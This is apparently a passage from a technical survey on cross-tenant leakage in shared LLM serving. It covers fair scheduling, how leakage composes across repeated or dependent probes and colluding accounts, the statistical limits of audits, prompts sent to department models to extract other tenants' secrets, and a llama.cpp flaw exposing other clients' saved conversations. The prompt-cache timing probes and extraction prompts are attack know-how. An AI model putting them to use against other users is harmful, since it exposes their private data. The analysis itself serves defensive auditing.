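The KV cache on the 40 GB card described earlier holds about 15,000 tokens, and the card's model accepts at most 2,048. With weights of 1 and 2, U = max(2,048, 30,000) = 30,000, so the two clients' service can differ by at most 60,000 units.

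Suppose the engine completes 2,000 units of work per second and serves only these two clients. In ten minutes it completes 1.2 million units, so each client gets between 570,000 and 630,000, or 47.5% to 52.5%. In one minute it completes 120,000 units, and the same limit allows one client to get 90,000 and the other 30,000. Because the limit does not depend on the length of the period, the guarantee is weaker over shorter periods.

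Sheng and colleagues prove that no scheduler can guarantee a difference smaller than w_q M if the engine never idles while work is waiting and never interrupts a request. In this example, w_q M is 30,000, half the guaranteed limit.

A client cannot save up credit while idle and then use it for a burst that shuts out everyone else. When the client returns, the scheduler raises its total to at least the lowest total among the clients already waiting.

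The bound covers how service is divided, not how much each client gets. If 100 clients are busy, each receives about a hundredth of the capacity, and B can still notice when A arrives. The result also depends on what counts as a client. Someone with ten accounts gets ten shares unless the provider groups the accounts, while thousands of people behind a relay's single account split one share.

The original scheduler also ignores cached prefixes. Switching between clients to keep their totals close can reduce cache reuse, since requests that share a prefix may no longer run close together. In 2025, Cao, Wang and colleagues addressed this in *Locality-Aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving*. Their scheduler gives each client an allowance. Among clients with some allowance left, it first serves the request with the longest cached prefix. A larger allowance permits more reuse but also a larger difference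 in service between clients.

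## From a bound on one channel to a claim about a whole service

A customer wants to know how much a stranger could learn or change through the whole service. Most research measures something narrower, such as how well one attack can detect one cached text from one delay. Small effects add up over many observations, but the rules for adding them hold only under conditions that a real service may not meet.

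### How a small advantage grows with repetition

Suppose B makes ten independent observations to find out whether A has sent a certain text, each with an advantage of 0.07. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, starts from the fact that two independent observations with advantages a and b have a joint advantage of at most

a + b − ab.

The last term corrects for cases in which both observations give the answer away, which a + b counts twice. Applied to all ten observations, this gives

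1 − (1 − 0.07)¹⁰ = 0.52,

whereas simply adding the ten advantages gives 0.70. At even odds, an advantage of 0.52 lets B guess right 76% of the time, compared with 53.5% after one observation.

B reaches this limit only with certain kinds of signal. The table shows two services from an earlier example. One gives B a faint clue every time, and the other reveals the answer in 7% of cases and otherwise gives no clue.

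| | Faint clue | Rare disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of one observation | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Advantage of ten observations | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Observations needed for an advantage of 0.5 | about 90 | 10 |
| Observations needed for an advantage of 0.9 | about 550 | 32 |

Faint clues often contradict each other, so their joint advantage grows only with the square root of their number. For clues that are equally likely to be wrong in either world, Kontorovich proves that the joint advantage from ten observations is at most √10 × 0.07 = 0.22. By contrast, a single disclosure settles the question regardless of what B sees later.

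The advantage of one observation therefore does not determine the advantage of many. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, identify what else matters. If B's observation has probability p in one world and q in the other, its score is

u = (p − q)/(p + q).

A score of 1 or −1 settles the question, and a score of 0 gives no information. Up to a constant factor, the joint advantage of k observations is the smaller of 1 and the average value of

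√(u₁² + … + u_k²).

A faint clue always scores 0.07 or −0.07, while a rare disclosure scores 1 or −1 in 7% of cases and 0 in the rest. The average size of the score is 0.07 for both, so a provider that expects customers to send many requests should publish the strength of its rare signals as well as the average advantage.

B can also choose each request after reading the earlier replies. Ghazi and Issa prove that the limit of 0.52 still holds, as long as each new observation gives B an advantage of at most 0.07 whatever B has already seen. Under the same condition, *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives the simple sum.

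In a prompt cache, B gets few useful repetitions because the first probe leaves a copy of the text in the cache. Sun and Xiao sent eight probes for the same uncached text almost at once, each from a new account. Only one probe per engine had to compute the text, an average of 1.6 to 3.1 per burst on clusters of two and four engines. They also pooled results from separate trials to imitate repetition without this obstacle. For 7,168-token texts in an unprotected cache, a single probe had an advantage of 0.41 to 0.49, while 32 pooled probes reached 0.91 to 0.97. A low advantage for one probe therefore protects a customer only if an observer cannot collect many fresh readings. An observer could collect them if, for example, the customer sent the same text every day.

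### When observations depend on each other

Requests on one engine share a queue and a cache, so their delays are rarely independent. Suppose that if A has sent the text, a fault marks exactly one of B's ten replies in 70% of cases, and each reply is equally likely to be marked. If A has not sent it, none is marked. Each reply on its own has an advantage of 0.07, but the ten together have an advantage of 0.70, which is more than the limit of 0.52 for independent observations. That limit does not apply here because each unmarked reply makes a mark on the remaining ones more likely. After nine unmarked replies, the tenth is marked with probability 0.07/0.37, or 19%.

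Even the simple sum can fail when the observations depend on each other. Sun and Xiao give an example with two observations, which could be the delays of B's probe and of another request by B. In each run, a fair coin decides whether the other request is fast or slow. The probe's speed matches the other request's if the probe hits the cache and differs if it misses.

| | Cache hit | Cache miss |
|---|---|---|
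| Probe is fast | 50% | 50% |
| Other request is fast | 50% | 50% |
| Speeds match | 100% | 0% |

Each delay alone gives B an advantage of 0, so the two advantages sum to 0. But B can compare the two delays and tell with certainty whether the probe hit. Two teams that each test one channel would both report that their part of the service is safe.

The chain rule for total variation distance gives the condition for adding limits on two channels X and Y:

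advantage of X and Y together ≤ advantage of X + average advantage of Y once B knows X.

In the coin example, the last term is 1. Suppose a provider shows that timing gives an observer an advantage of at most 0.03, that usage counts give at most 0.01 to an observer who already knows the timing, and that the wording of replies gives at most 0.02 to one who knows both. The total is then at most 0.06, which would not follow if each limit had been shown without considering the other channels.

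Sun and Xiao's system for hiding cache hits, Isonomy, has the same problem. They estimated an advantage of at most 0.07 from a probe's own delay, and their load visibility test gave a limit of 0.074 for a single listener. Adding these figures would not limit what an observer learns from both. Their theorem covers both only if there is a limit on the probability that the probe changes anything the observer sees of its other requests. This probability is at least as large as the load visibility and may be much larger. An outside tester cannot measure it directly, because that would require comparing the same run with and without the probe, and an outsider sees each run only once.

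### When one observer has several accounts

Some guarantees apply to each account separately. Burnat (2026), in *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion*, examines services that search a tenant's documents and pass the best matches to a model. To protect individual documents, such a service can add random noise to its search scores, so that each account gets a differential privacy guarantee with parameter γ. If k accounts search the same documents and pool their results, the guarantee for the group weakens roughly to

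√k × γ.

With γ = 1 for each account, ten accounts together have γ ≈ 3.16 and fifty have γ ≈ 7.07. Burnat's full formula has a second term that these approximations omit, and it raises the guaranteed limits to about 3.9 and 10.7. Ten accounts together could therefore have an advantage as high as 0.96 in detecting whether a particular document is present, compared with at most 0.46 for one account, even though no account has exceeded its own limit.

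The square root depends on the service adding fresh Gaussian noise to each search. A provider that has only a guarantee for each account and doesn't know how the noise works has to use the simple sum, which is γ = 10 for ten accounts. Similarly, *Big Bird* (2025) reports that the specification of a web system for measuring advertising acknowledges that privacy losses add up if the companies using it collude.

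Burnat proposes an audit that certifies a limit for groups up to a declared size, but the method for estimating a group's size may fail if its members deliberately behave differently from one another. The analysis mainly concerns colleagues who are allowed to search the same documents. If access control works, accounts outside the tenant learn nothing through the search, however many there are.

A customer should ask how many accounts a stated limit covers. The limit that Sun and Xiao set for Isonomy applies to a probe from any account, but only to one probe at a time, so an observer may still learn more by pooling many probes.

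### What a test can establish

The influence measured in a successful attack is a lower bound on the actual influence, apart from sampling error. To avoid overstating the result, Sun and Xiao used half of their probes to choose a decision rule and the other half to measure its advantage.

A failed attack proves much less. Ideally, testers would estimate the total variation distance itself, because it covers every rule an observer might use. This does not work directly for response times, because two precisely measured times almost never match, so the estimated distance is 1 even if both sets come from the same distribution. Grouping the times helps only partly. When Sun and Xiao randomly split about 9,000 measurements from one distribution, the estimated distance between the halves was still 0.375 with 2,048 groups. It fell to 0.008 with two groups, but such coarse grouping would hide many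 real differences.

Testers therefore choose particular decision rules, and a negative result applies only to those rules. Sun and Xiao checked the sensitivity of seven rules by altering half of the same measurements and counting how often each rule detected the change. A rule that could not detect the change would still give a positive result in about 5% of trials.

| Change to the response times | Trials in which the rules detected it |
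|---|---|
| Spread 10% wider | 94% to 100% |
| Every reply 20 milliseconds later or earlier | 7% to 14% |
| A random tenth 150 milliseconds earlier and another tenth 150 milliseconds later | 2% to 7% |

A service could therefore change the timing of a fifth of replies by 150 milliseconds and still pass nearly every time.

The choice of rule can matter even when the cache has no defence. For 2,048-token hits, a rule based on one time limit had an advantage close to zero, but a rule that sorted the times into 32 groups gave some evidence of a difference on clusters of four and eight engines.

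The number of trials limits how small an effect a test can exclude. If a service leaked nothing, Sun and Xiao's upper limit on the advantage would exceed 0.088 in only 5% of tests with 1,000 probes of each kind, so they treat a higher limit as evidence of a leak. With 9,000 probes of each kind, this threshold falls to 0.029, making the test about three times as sensitive. For the same reason, Gu and colleagues' audit of 17 commercial services could reveal shared caches but could not rule out weak leaks.

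Running many tests also produces false alarms. Sun and Xiao compared 62 upper limits with the levels that noise alone would rarely exceed, and three were above them. About three would be above by chance even if there were no leak, so these results are not evidence of one. A provider that published only the other 59 would make the evidence against a leak look stronger than it is.

### Zero leaks in a fixed set of prompts

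In *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a design that gives each department of a company its own model instance. Three simulated departments held salary records, budget plans and notes on algorithms. The researchers asked each department's model for the others' secrets, with prompts such as a request for HR employees' salaries. They defined the cross-tenant leakage rate as the share of such prompts that reveal another department's information, averaged over the six ordered pairs of attacker and victim.

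No prompt succeeded, so the measured rate was zero. The upper limit on the true rate depends on the number of prompts tested, n. If the prompts are an independent random sample of those an attacker might use, the 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n.

| Prompts tried without success | 95% upper limit on the leakage rate |
|---|---|
| 6, one for each pair | 39% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
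| 600 | 0.5% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

The 127 test runs that Zhang and colleagues count are 55 attacks on the surrounding infrastructure and 72 tests of whether the system deletes data after use, so they do not supply the missing number of prompts. Without that number, the result gives no numerical limit.

Even a limit based on 6,000 prompts would not cover an attacker who studies the failures and tries something else. Rerunning the same prompts after every software update still helps detect new faults, but it does not widen the range of attacks the test covers.

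The leakage rate also covers only what the model writes. In the infrastructure tests, 2 of 35 attacks on database credentials succeeded, and 2 of 20 log entries visible to a tenant contained leaked data. If the credential attacks were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 17%. A weak password or a shared log could therefore expose a department's data while the leakage rate stayed at zero.

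### Faults outside the model

Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, found a more serious failure in llama.cpp, a program for running models on one's own machine. Its server can also handle several clients, each with its own API key. If the operator allows it, clients can save a conversation's state and restore it later. The server checked that a client's key was valid, but not that the saved conversation belonged to that client.

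The researchers had one client save a conversation containing a random code and had another client, with a different key, restore it. This worked in all 200 trials, 50 with each of four models. They then asked the model to continue the conversation and recorded whether it wrote out the code.

| Model | State restored | Code reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
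| Nemotron 3 Nano | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Phi-4 reasoning plus | 50 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| All | 200 of 200 | 126 of 200 |

The difference between the two columns shows why a test should check more than the model's text. With Phi-4, the other client obtained the conversation every time, but this was visible in the text only once. If the true rate of visible leaks were 2%, a tester who read only the text from 50 prompts would have a 36% chance of finding none.

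The same study measured the timing of a shared prompt cache. Ibrahim and colleagues could perfectly distinguish 50 requests with cached text from 50 without for all four models, even over an internet connection. An operator could close that channel with a salt for each client, but the saved conversations would still be open to everyone with a valid key, and adding the ownership check to protect them would not fix the timing leak.

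Prompts also remained in the server's memory. After 12 clients had used one server in turn, the researchers recovered text from 11 of them by reading the memory of the running process, which a client on the network cannot do. Clearing some of the data structures reduced the recovered text by 69%, but text from 11 clients was still there. The percentage reduction in leftover data is therefore a poor measure of how many people remain exposed.

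These experiments show how a guarantee about one channel can be valid and still not protect a customer whose data leaks through another. They were controlled experiments on consumer software, so they do not measure how often commercial services fail. *Big Bird* divides a privacy analysis into a formal property, a model of how the system behaves, and a proof that the modelled system has the property. If the model leaves out something the real system does, the proof can be correct even though the customer does not get the promised protection. For example, a model of caches and queues would have this defect if it included no operation for restoring a saved conversation.

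Developers can partly close the gap by testing the real code against the model. For Isonomy's execution mode, Sun and Xiao ran the real scheduler twice in each test scenario, once with a hidden cache hit and once without. When only dummy tokens filled the space left by the hit, all 12,673 pairs of runs agreed. When other customers' requests could also use that space, as in normal operation, the protected request received its first token at a different time in 28 of 9,673 pairs. Most of these differences arose when two requests were due to leave the gateway at exactly the same moment. The check covered the scheduling decisions of one engine, but not routing between engines or the real duration of each step.

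A rough calculation shows how much such faults matter. Suppose a service limits the advantage to ε when it works as modelled, and a fault outside the model occurs with probability f. In the worst case the fault reveals everything, so the overall advantage is at most

(1 − f)ε + f.

With ε = 0.01 and f = 0.02, the limit is 0.030. Reducing ε tenfold lowers the limit only to 0.021, while halving f lowers it to 0.020. A provider with these values would gain more from checking who owns each saved conversation than from hiding delays more precisely. But f is usually unknown, and a bug may affect every request of a certain kind, as it did in all 200 trials.
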